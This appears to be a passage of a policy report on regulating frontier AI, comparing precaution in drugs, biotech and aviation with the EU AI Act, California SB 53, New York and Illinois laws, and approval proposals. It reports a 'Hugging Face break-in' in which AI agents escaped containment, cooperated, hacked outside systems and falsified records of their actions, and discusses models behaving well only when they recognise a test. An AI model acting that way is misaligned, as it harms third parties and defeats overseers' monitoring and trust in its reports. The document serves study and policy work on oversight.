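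Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 supposed false alarms. About a third turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the science was unsettled. Most of the rest were scares that no regulator had acted on, or cases where removing one risk had created another. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

The conclusion is too strong for the method. The 88 cases are accusations, most of them from a handful of books and articles by critics of regulation, so four out of 88 is not the share of cautious rules that prove mistaken. In many cases the critics chose bad examples, which reflects their judgment more than the regulators' record. A fair estimate would start from a list of rules and check how each one turned out.

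The definition also makes false alarms hard to find. A case counts as a false alarm only if a government acted and later evidence gives at least 67% confidence that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. Such evidence is rare. Hansen and Tickner mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. An alarm can stay unsettled for decades while the rule remains in force. Comparing only the cases that science has settled would be more informative, and among those, real risks still outnumber false alarms by about seven to one.

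In a hostile commentary on the Cambridge Network's site, the Scientific Alliance calls the review's test for high confidence subjective and objects to the group of cases it classes as unsettled, which includes mobile phones and genetically modified crops. The Alliance also says the review treats the safety of the MMR vaccine as unsettled. That seems mistaken, since the chapter uses the vaccine as an example of a scare on which no regulator acted.

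A more basic problem is that a rule can do great harm without being a false alarm. Reactors can melt down, apps do misuse data and some drugs don't work, so none of the rules above that did harm would count as false alarms. The review is reasonable evidence that regulators seldom invent dangers, but it doesn't show whether their rules against real dangers do more harm than they prevent.

### What carries over to AI

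Like drug companies, AI developers know more about their products than anyone else. A former medical director of a drug company told Senate hearings before the 1962 drug law that by the time doctors learned what the company had known about a product from the start, the company had two newer ones to sell. Frontier developers replace their models even faster. This is a reason to require developers to disclose or prove certain things before release, regardless of whether the FDA is too slow.

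Several of these technologies also carried the risk of mistakes that nobody could undo. Thalidomide permanently harmed children, and nobody could have recalled an infectious bacterium once it was released, just as nobody could recall stolen model weights. But some rules are hard to undo too, such as those that lead to dismantling reactors. The NIH could relax its guidelines by issuing a new document, and a temporary limit on training is closer to those guidelines in how easily it can be reversed.

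The German case suggests that rule-makers should consider what people will use instead. If a rule stops only the most careful AI developers, customers may move to careless ones, much as the German grid moved to coal. If it covers every frontier developer, people would mainly keep using existing models, which are more familiar but not harmless.

The app study applies less well to rules for frontier models. The losses it found came from a very large number of small developers who could not predict which of their apps would succeed, and for whom a lawyer's bill could determine whether they launched one. The few frontier developers can afford lawyers. The study is much more relevant to a law that imposes paperwork on everyone who builds a product with AI, where useful products that never launched would be just as hard to notice.

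Another Asilomar would probably be harder to achieve in AI, even though there are few frontier developers. In 1974 most of the scientists worked in universities and many depended on the NIH for money, so the NIH, which wrote the guidelines, could enforce them by withholding grants. Private investors and customers pay for frontier AI, and nobody in government has comparable power over the developers' budgets. In the race for insulin, scientists also quickly looked for ways around the guidelines once there was a fortune to be made.

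Another difference is that a drug stays chemically the same during years of trials, while an AI model held back that long would be obsolete. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider the FDA's staged process a useful pattern for approving AI models, but warn that American administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. They also note that the United States created its aviation regulator after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and doubt that people could recover in the same way from a system more intelligent than humans.

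In 1959 an air passenger in the United States or Canada had a 1-in-25,000 chance of a fatal accident on each departure, and the risk in the United States and the EU is now about 1 in 29 million, according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*. Better engines and instruments account for some of the improvement, but regulators could at least count crashes to see whether their rules were working.

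The NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines because scientists accepted that a bacterium that could not survive in the gut, or infect a mouse, was unlikely to start an epidemic. Drug regulators also have an agreed test, which is to compare patients who get the drug with patients who don't. Nobody has an equally convincing test of whether people will keep control of a more capable AI model. Until someone does, officials who copy Asilomar can impose strict precautions, but they won't know when it is safe to relax them.

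## What do the AI laws in force require, and what have they achieved?

Laws on frontier AI require developers to write down how they manage the worst risks, keep to what they wrote, and tell the government when something goes badly wrong. Lawmakers have mostly not prescribed a safety test, because there is no agreed one. None of these laws requires official approval before a developer trains or releases a model. Two of them, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, already apply. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, but its main duties begin a year later.

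### From threshold to fine

All four laws select developers by the computing power they use. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. That would take nearly four months on 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. New York and Illinois use the same threshold, while the EU's is a tenth of that. Developers can calculate computing power before training starts, but it is a crude measure of danger because a better training method can produce a more capable model with fewer operations. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider whether outsiders could verify which models meet them.

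The state laws require much more of large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. This saves small companies legal costs, which is sensible given the harm the GDPR may have done to small app developers. But a new company with billions from investors and little revenue could train a frontier model without publishing a safety framework. It would still have to report serious incidents, but in all three states the penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers.

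A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it protects the weights of unreleased models, and how it handles the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. The company must follow its framework and, when it releases a new model, publish a summary of its risk assessments and of outsiders' role in them. The states let the developer choose the tests. The AI Act is a little more specific and requires adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

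The states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Developers must report any harm that results from such a risk, and any loss of control or theft of weights that injures or kills someone. They must also report when a model deceives them to get around controls and thereby shows that the catastrophic risk has materially increased.

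California and Illinois forbid developers from silencing or punishing staff who report a serious danger. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage such dangers, so other employees, such as a programmer who notices a problem, have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

The table takes the states' terms from SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The EU column follows the AI Act, mainly Articles 51, 55 and 101, and covers only general-purpose models that pose what the act calls systemic risk. Its deadlines in days come from the EU's voluntary code of practice.

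| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Main duties | Evaluate models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | Publish and follow a framework, publish a report on each new model, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Same as California, plus registration every two years, but no whistleblower section | Same as California, plus yearly registration and a yearly independent audit |
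| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
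| Start | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The penalties differ far more than the duties. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could face an EU fine of up to $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation is about $1 million. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate a frontier model there without registering, but the specific penalty for not registering is $1,000 a day.

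The European Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model itself, and restrict a model or remove it from the market. The state laws give no office the power to halt training or withdraw a model, so they help governments see what developers are doing but do much less to help governments limit, correct or stop it.

### Why California asked for evidence first

SB 53 is modest partly because of politics. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing this one. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry also weakened SB 53 on safety and liability.

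There is also a serious argument for a modest first law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the approach "trust but verify". Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. California risked acting too early or too late, so it wrote first rules that should produce the evidence for later ones. In the economic models, waiting was worthwhile only if people learned something in the meantime. SB 53 is an attempt to learn without making anyone wait, and California will have lost little if the danger turns out to be small.

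This reasoning appeals to some critics of precaution. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The institute also published the 2024 report that criticised the precautionary principle.

But the argument works only if the law collects the right evidence, and SB 53's definition of an incident makes this doubtful. Apart from the clause on deception, a developer has to report only after somebody has been injured or a catastrophe has happened. Reports of near misses are more useful for preventing a first catastrophe, but SB 53 mostly doesn't require them.

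The Hugging Face break-in was a near miss of this kind. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't cover the break-in, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers this a mistake. The break-in injured nobody, and nothing suggests that the damage came near $1 billion. The deception clause might have applied, since METR found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions. But the clause excludes tests designed to elicit deception and requires the deception to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI had designed its tests to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the clause applied.

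New York's legislature originally passed a wider definition. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, the first version covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm and required a yearly independent audit. The final version uses California's definition and requires no audit. An attack by hundreds of escaped agents would have been much more likely to count under the original wording.

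New York kept a shorter deadline. OpenAI staff connected the attack with their own agents on 20 July. If the incident had counted, California would have given the company until 4 August to report it, and New York until 23 July at the latest. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, once a developer learns enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if its managers haven't reached that conclusion. This is a better rule for a company whose leaders overlook warning signs. Either deadline would have been too late to interrupt the attack, which was over by 13 July.

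### The record so far

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and the public knows very little about what developers have reported under it. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and must publish anonymised summaries every year, starting in January 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how many reports it has received, if any. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029.

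There seems to have been no fine or order under any of the four laws. This is less surprising in Europe, where the Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report by the news site Rapporteur that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies have since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission has also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

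New York is still setting up its oversight of AI developers. It opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, will oversee developers and can charge them for the cost of doing so. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that the governor announced the office's first full-time employee in September, with more to follow. On 17 November the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

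The most useful addition may be a research centre at Binghamton University, which has $55 million in donations and capital. The Paypers reports that the centre will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks. Without its own testers, DIGIT would have to trust much of what developers tell it.

Evidence that developers comply on paper is easier to find than evidence that they act more safely. Published frameworks are weak evidence that the laws work, because the major developers had them before any state required them. The California Legislature acknowledged this in SB 53 but added that not all developers reported consistently. A case where a developer added a safeguard or postponed a release because of the law would be stronger evidence, but none is well documented.

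The best-documented case is discouraging. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI tested its most capable models with some safeguards disabled and its monitors off. OpenAI made its later changes in response to the break-in, though one failure doesn't prove that the law has no effect.

The evidence changed OpenAI's position on SB 53. In August the company asked California to strengthen the law, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require monitoring of models during training and evaluation to catch conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI has an interest in this requirement because it has already had to improve its own monitoring and the law would make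 its rivals do the same, but the proposal could still be a good one.

In November California published its own recommendations for new legislation, including safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers, and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). This is roughly how an evidence-first policy is supposed to develop, except that the evidence came from an attack on another company rather than from the reports SB 53 requires.

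### Who sets the standard?

The most common complaint about these laws is that companies write their own standards, which is largely true of the American ones. A company can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. Because it can be fined for breaking that framework, its lawyers have a reason to keep the promises vague.

A developer can also lower its standards later without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If its state framework included a pledge to pause, like the one Anthropic dropped in February 2026, the developer could remove it in the same way.

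Defenders of the laws can reply that a promise is worth more when breaking it is illegal, even if the company can later withdraw it. The state laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Defenders can also argue that officials might write a worse standard than the companies would.

New York and Illinois have each tried to make it harder for developers to fudge their frameworks. California requires developers to describe how they approach each topic, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle it and lets DIGIT add disclosure rules. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, the fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor must be able to see unredacted documents. The developer then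 has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

These are good safeguards against a dishonest audit, but the auditor only checks whether the developer has obeyed the law and followed its own framework, so a developer with low standards could pass every year. Developers also choose and pay their auditors, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again may be reluctant to find fault.

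The EU has a similar problem. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, for example about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

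Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept in their report that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One of them now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, so their criticisms of SB 53 are perhaps more informative than their support for it.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer may use its most capable model for months before selling it, or never sell it. The state laws don't require a developer to publish a report on a model until it deploys the model, which means making it available to somebody else for purposes other than development or evaluation. The laws would not have required a report on the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

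The laws also cover internal use. A large developer's framework has to address it, and incidents count even if they happen during internal use. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These provisions would let officials learn about a dangerous prototype before customers do, but only if the developer has recognised the danger. The OpenAI leaders who handled the early incident had not recognised it. The summaries are also confidential, so independent researchers couldn't point out what a company had missed.

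The AI Act is ambiguous about models used only inside a company. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may come from development. Neither the Act nor SB 53 clearly required OpenAI to keep its monitors on during the tests. This gap will matter more as developers use their models to build the next ones, because a model could have a large effect on AI development even if it has no outside customers. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list recursive self-improvement among the problems that California has not yet dealt with.

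### Can Washington override the states?

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws if they obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Mondaq quotes the order's criticism of "50 discordant State" standards. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to persuade a court to block it, or Congress would have to pass a law that overrides it. New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act eight days after the order and the final version in March 2026, and Illinois passed SB 315 that summer.

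State safety laws for frontier AI developers conflict less than the number of AI bills suggests. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), but these cover everything from deepfakes to biased hiring software. Only three states have broad safety laws for frontier developers, and much of the wording is identical. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that the three have in effect created a national standard, since developers will offer their models in those states and everywhere else. A developer can satisfy all three laws by meeting the strictest version of each duty, which should be affordable for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The drawback is that New York gave up its audit requirement and its wider definition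 of an incident to achieve some of this consistency.

A better argument for federal override is that developers sell the same model across the country, so the strictest state can end up making rules for people who never elected its legislature. California and Illinois seem to accept some of this reasoning, since both forbid their own cities and counties to make separate rules for frontier developers. But this argument supports a national law, and there isn't one yet. The administration has relied on the voluntary White House Accord. Overriding the state laws before a national law exists would leave American developers with fewer binding duties than they have now. SB 53 already gives way to any federal law that overrides it, and all three states let developers follow a federal incident-reporting system instead of the state's own, if it is at least roughly as strict.

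The elections of November 2026 made a sweeping federal override of state AI laws much less likely. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act. The new version would set a federal minimum, overriding only state laws that are less strict. It would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement.

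Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes, and the bill probably needs Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overturning a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Once the new Congress meets in January, Republicans will also need Democratic votes to pass a federal law that overrides the state laws. Unless the two parties compromise, the main federal threat to the state laws will come through the courts.

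The states may move faster. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. If those states copy California's law, developers will face much the same duties in more places, but if each state writes its own, the president will have more grounds for complaining about discordant laws.

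## How would approval before training or release work?

The disclosure laws let a developer release any model it is willing to describe. Approval regulation would make the developer wait until a public body had accepted evidence that the model was safe, as drug companies and aircraft makers already must for their products. In late 2026, two developers, a congresswoman and the governor of California proposed partial versions of this. Most of their plans are weaker than approval regulation because they would let officials block a model but would not make developers wait for permission.

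### One model, from plan to release

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The approval system in this example is invented, but most of its parts come from real proposals.

Officials need criteria they can check in advance, so they start with computing power and company size. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test improves on the state laws, which exempt companies with rich investors and little revenue from most duties.

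Before training, the developer files a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer can't just submit test results, but must also explain why they mean that nothing terrible will happen. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer might make: the model cannot cause a catastrophe, controls around it would prevent one, it would behave well even though it could do harm, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. The first is the easiest to test, but developers won't be able to use it as their models become more capable.

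Part of the case might be that agents running on the model won't break into other people's computers. The developer divides this into smaller claims, each needing its own evidence: the barriers around the agents hold, monitors detect attempts to get past them, and staff can halt the agents in time. If a reviewer had asked OpenAI for such a case before the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, the claim about monitors would have failed at once because OpenAI wasn't running monitors on those tests.

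Someone other than the developer then tests the claims. Under California's November recommendations, licensed private organisations would turn state standards into tests and give officials their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could revoke their licences. It would also consider assigning testers instead of letting developers hire them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, cites credit rating agencies as a warning, because they took fees from banks and gave top grades to risky mortgage securities before the financial crisis.

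Officials also need a standard. If the standard were that at most one agent in 10,000 may escape from its sandbox, testers would need about 30,000 runs without an escape to be 95% confident that a model met it. But if the developer then ran 1,200 agents, roughly as many as OpenAI had in July, a model that only just met the standard would have an 11% chance of at least one escape. The approval would therefore have to limit how many agents run at once. These figures also assume that agents act independently, but OpenAI's had worked together.

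The exact figure may matter less than who has the burden of proof. When the evidence is inconclusive, the developer can go ahead if the burden is on officials, but otherwise has to wait.

The regulator might refuse only in part, by allowing the model to run inside a secure computing cluster but forbidding its sale, or by approving a version without internet access. It should give written reasons for a refusal, so that the developer can fix the fault and apply again, or appeal to a court. The appeal has to be quick, because a developer like Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models and would gain little by winning after a year. A deadline for the regulator would help, but the law must then specify whether a missed deadline counts as approval, as it did in American drug law before 1962, or as refusal.

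After release, the developer monitors for misuse, reports incidents and sends major updates back to the testers. The regulator can narrow or withdraw its approval if the evidence changes. This doesn't work for a model whose weights anyone may download, because nobody can recall the copies. Approving such a release therefore needs a stricter standard.

### Why is review at release too late?

A model can do damage before it is released. A reviewer who waited for release would never have seen the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Thieves can copy a model's weights as soon as they exist. Developers also use new models in their own research. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that such systems have insider-level access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who took over one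 of these research agents could subtly influence the models it helps to build.

The FDA controls drug trials as well as sales. The equivalent for AI would be separate permission for training, internal use and release.

Before training, there is no model to test, so a review can cover only the security of the computers, the monitoring, and the points at which the developer will stop and run tests. A review before internal use is probably the most valuable, because testers can examine the finished model before it has access to anything important.

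Lorica, who is wary of new regulation, thinks it is practical in principle to require evaluation before a model helps build its successor, though he asks who would set the criteria. He is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use first. His doubt seems right, because members of the public never give a model access to a developer's training systems, so their use would not show what the model would do with that access.

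AI companies now accept more oversight of how they use their own models than they used to. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let a court stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally. In a mostly hostile post, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi calls this provision a big improvement and thinks the idea would have been hopeless before the Hugging Face incident.

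### How far does the comparison with drugs hold?

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as government licensing that depends at least partly on a required minimum of experiments. They think simply copying the FDA's system would work badly for frontier AI, because the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, risks can spread, and many different people help build and use a model.

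A drug trial needs an agreed endpoint, the result that counts as success or failure, such as a patient's blood pressure after six months. No such endpoint exists for whether people will keep control of a model, but narrower questions have one. Testers can record whether an agent left its sandbox, or whether novices complete more steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure with a model's help than without it. Approval based on such tests would be useful, as long as nobody mistook it for proof that the model is safe in general.

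Trials must also be repeatable, which seems easier with AI than with medicine because testers can run one task thousands of times without risking a patient. But a model, unlike a drug, may recognise that it is being tested. In OpenAI's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested or trained. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass 30,000 tests, but the 95% confidence would not apply to its behaviour outside them.

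A drug also stays the same after approval, whereas a model's behaviour depends on its safeguards and changes when its developer retrains it or a customer gives it new tools. A regulator would therefore have to approve a model together with its safeguards and permissions. According to The Decoder, Amodei prefers the comparison with aviation. It fits this problem better because aviation regulators approve an aircraft's design and then separately approve major changes to it. The comparison is weaker in another way, because engineers know why wings break and nobody understands a frontier model that well.

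Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods. A government could start by requiring approval only for claims that have good endpoints, then add others as the tests improve. The risk is that developers build dangerous models before there are good tests for them.

### The proposals of late 2026

Anthropic circulated its draft bill in Congress in October. The table follows Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) for that draft and Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* for Amodei's 30 November essay. OpenAI's row comes from its statement of the same day. The FRONTIER Act row combines The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* with the changes Lau and colleagues describe.

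| | Trigger | Standard | Who decides | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | Very large models from developers with high AI revenue or research spending | Foreseeable, near-term risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model | A federal judge, if the Department of Commerce asks | Halt release or use, including internal use |
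| Amodei's principles | Training or internal use of a new frontier model | No unacceptable risk; safety must keep up with capability | Regulators, after tests by agencies or licensed organisations | Block training, internal use or release; 60 to 90 days' wait before a new model helps with research |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Each new level of capability | Sufficient safeguards, starting with whether people can monitor the model | Nobody named | None stated |
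| Reworked FRONTIER Act | Incidents, and the use of AI to build new models | A dangerous model | The federal government | Halt deployment, in the version introduced last summer |
| California's recommendations | Training, development and release by large developers | State safety standards; for a shutdown, compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | State officials, with court review afterwards | Immediate shutdown; limits on recursive self-improvement |

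OpenAI's plan comes closest to approval in principle, because developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before going further. But this requirement would mean little unless someone had the job of judging whether developers had met it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls the plan "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

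Anthropic's draft has the opposite weakness, since it names the judge but requires the government to prove an imminent catastrophe. thezvi complains that the thresholds are too high for the Hugging Face attack to have triggered anything. The complaint is fair about halting a model, but the draft does require developers to report a model that breaks containment and gets into outside systems, according to Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI finds the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

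Amodei's essay, published six weeks after news of the draft broke, goes much further than the draft. Cimino had explained that some of Amodei's ideas were too new for Anthropic to have put into legal language. Some critics think even the essay is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei replies that authoritarian states must not build such AI first and that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable".

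### Would companies write rules for themselves?

Each author has something to gain. Anthropic already delays and restricts its own models, so a compulsory wait would impose similar burdens on its rivals. Logan Kilpatrick of Google, one of those rivals, said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

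Anthropic also has a reason to want a single, slow process for shutting down a model, because in June the government used export controls to make it suspend two models for nearly three weeks. CNA reports that under the draft, the Department of Commerce would be the only federal body that could act to suspend a model, but Cimino says the bill doesn't replace export controls or other national security powers. The bill needs to make clear whether the government could still use those powers to suspend a model.

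OpenAI has paused training at a cost and wants competitors to accept the same limits, but its plan does not specify who would enforce them. Politicians have interests too. Governor Newsom, a likely presidential candidate, now recommends outside audits and a kill switch. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that both were in SB 1047, the bill he vetoed in 2024.

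The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of how such interests lead to regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and that the rules operate mainly for its benefit, above all by keeping competitors out. The American airline regulator, for example, had not allowed any new major carrier since Congress created it in 1938. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes the same charge against Amodei's plan. He says that regulation for companies that can afford large legal teams lets those companies write the rules and shut others out.

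The size thresholds partly address this concern, because small companies would need no approval. Several of the largest developers also fought SB 1047 fiercely, which seems unlikely if they wanted regulation to keep out competitors. Stigler's followers could reply that firms promote the rules they write themselves and fight the rest. Anthropic's draft gives that reply some support, because it would let developers pay their own evaluators, and Cimino admits that the company hasn't worked out how to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a developer looks for the most lenient evaluator.

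A captured regulator could also protect incumbents by reviewing new models slowly, since models already on the market would keep selling while challengers waited. Setting fixed deadlines and reviewing old models to the same standard as new ones would reduce this advantage. Having the state assign evaluators, as California is considering, would stop developers from choosing their own, which is the most obvious way to get a lenient judgment. These measures would make a regulator harder to capture but wouldn't guarantee its independence.

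### Who should be able to switch a model off?

Under Anthropic's draft, officials would need a judge's order before they could stop a model. Cimino compares this to the urgent court orders that already exist for workplace dangers, and argues that a power this large needs protection against abuse. thezvi replies that workplace dangers are ordinary, while a mistake with a frontier model may be permanent, so officials should shut the model down before arguing the case.

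California's experts chose to have a shutdown take effect at once, after which the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, lift it when the danger has passed, and investigate what happened. According to CalMatters, the power would apply when a company refuses to contain its own system.

California's design is better for a fast-moving danger, but a quicker order would not have helped against the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own agents until it was over. How well such orders work therefore depends heavily on monitoring and prompt reports to officials. Developers must also be able to carry out an order, so the California panel wants them to show in advance that they can shut their models down.

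Le Pogam's deeper objection is that Amodei spends pages on making AI trustworthy and none on the officials who would have the power to stop it. An official could threaten to delay a company's next model unless the company dropped a lawsuit or changed how its chatbot discussed the president. But Washington can already stop a model without an approval law, as its use of export controls in June showed. An approval law that required published reasons, independent testers and quick court review would restrain officials more than the present arrangement does. Exempting models that the government uses would remove much of this protection.

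Courts may also end up with the power of approval by default. thezvi reports that eight states are suing OpenAI and have asked the court to bar it from further tests of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. If they win, a judge with no technical staff will decide when OpenAI may test its models, while its rivals keep testing theirs.

The US Constitution limits what an approval law can do. Courts treat computer code as a kind of speech and are hostile to prior restraint, which means requiring official permission before someone may speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state to review films in advance only if the censor had the burden of proof and a court ruled promptly. If releasing a model counts as speech, a law that makes developers wait for approval would be highly vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, and Anthropic's draft would be much less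 vulnerable than California's plan.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did and not what it expressed. Refusing to approve a model because it can carry out cyberattacks targets its function in the same way, but refusing because of its political opinions would not, so the statute should list narrow grounds for refusal. Courts have not yet settled how to classify frontier models.

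Emergency shutdowns have a legal precedent. In 1908 the Supreme Court upheld Chicago's power to seize and destroy rotten food before its owner had a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. The main obstacle for a federal regulator is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which requires clear permission from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance, so an agency could not base an approval system on a vague old statute.

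If California required approval, it would face the complaint that it was governing business in other states. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld the state's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers raise nearly all of those pigs outside California. The ruling helps California defend controls on which models companies sell to Californians, but a limit on training in a Texas data centre would be harder to defend.

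The first obstacle to a federal law is political, because the president opposes binding rules. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin doubts that a strong general bill could survive a veto, but sees signs that a measure on kill switches might get enough votes to override one.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement?

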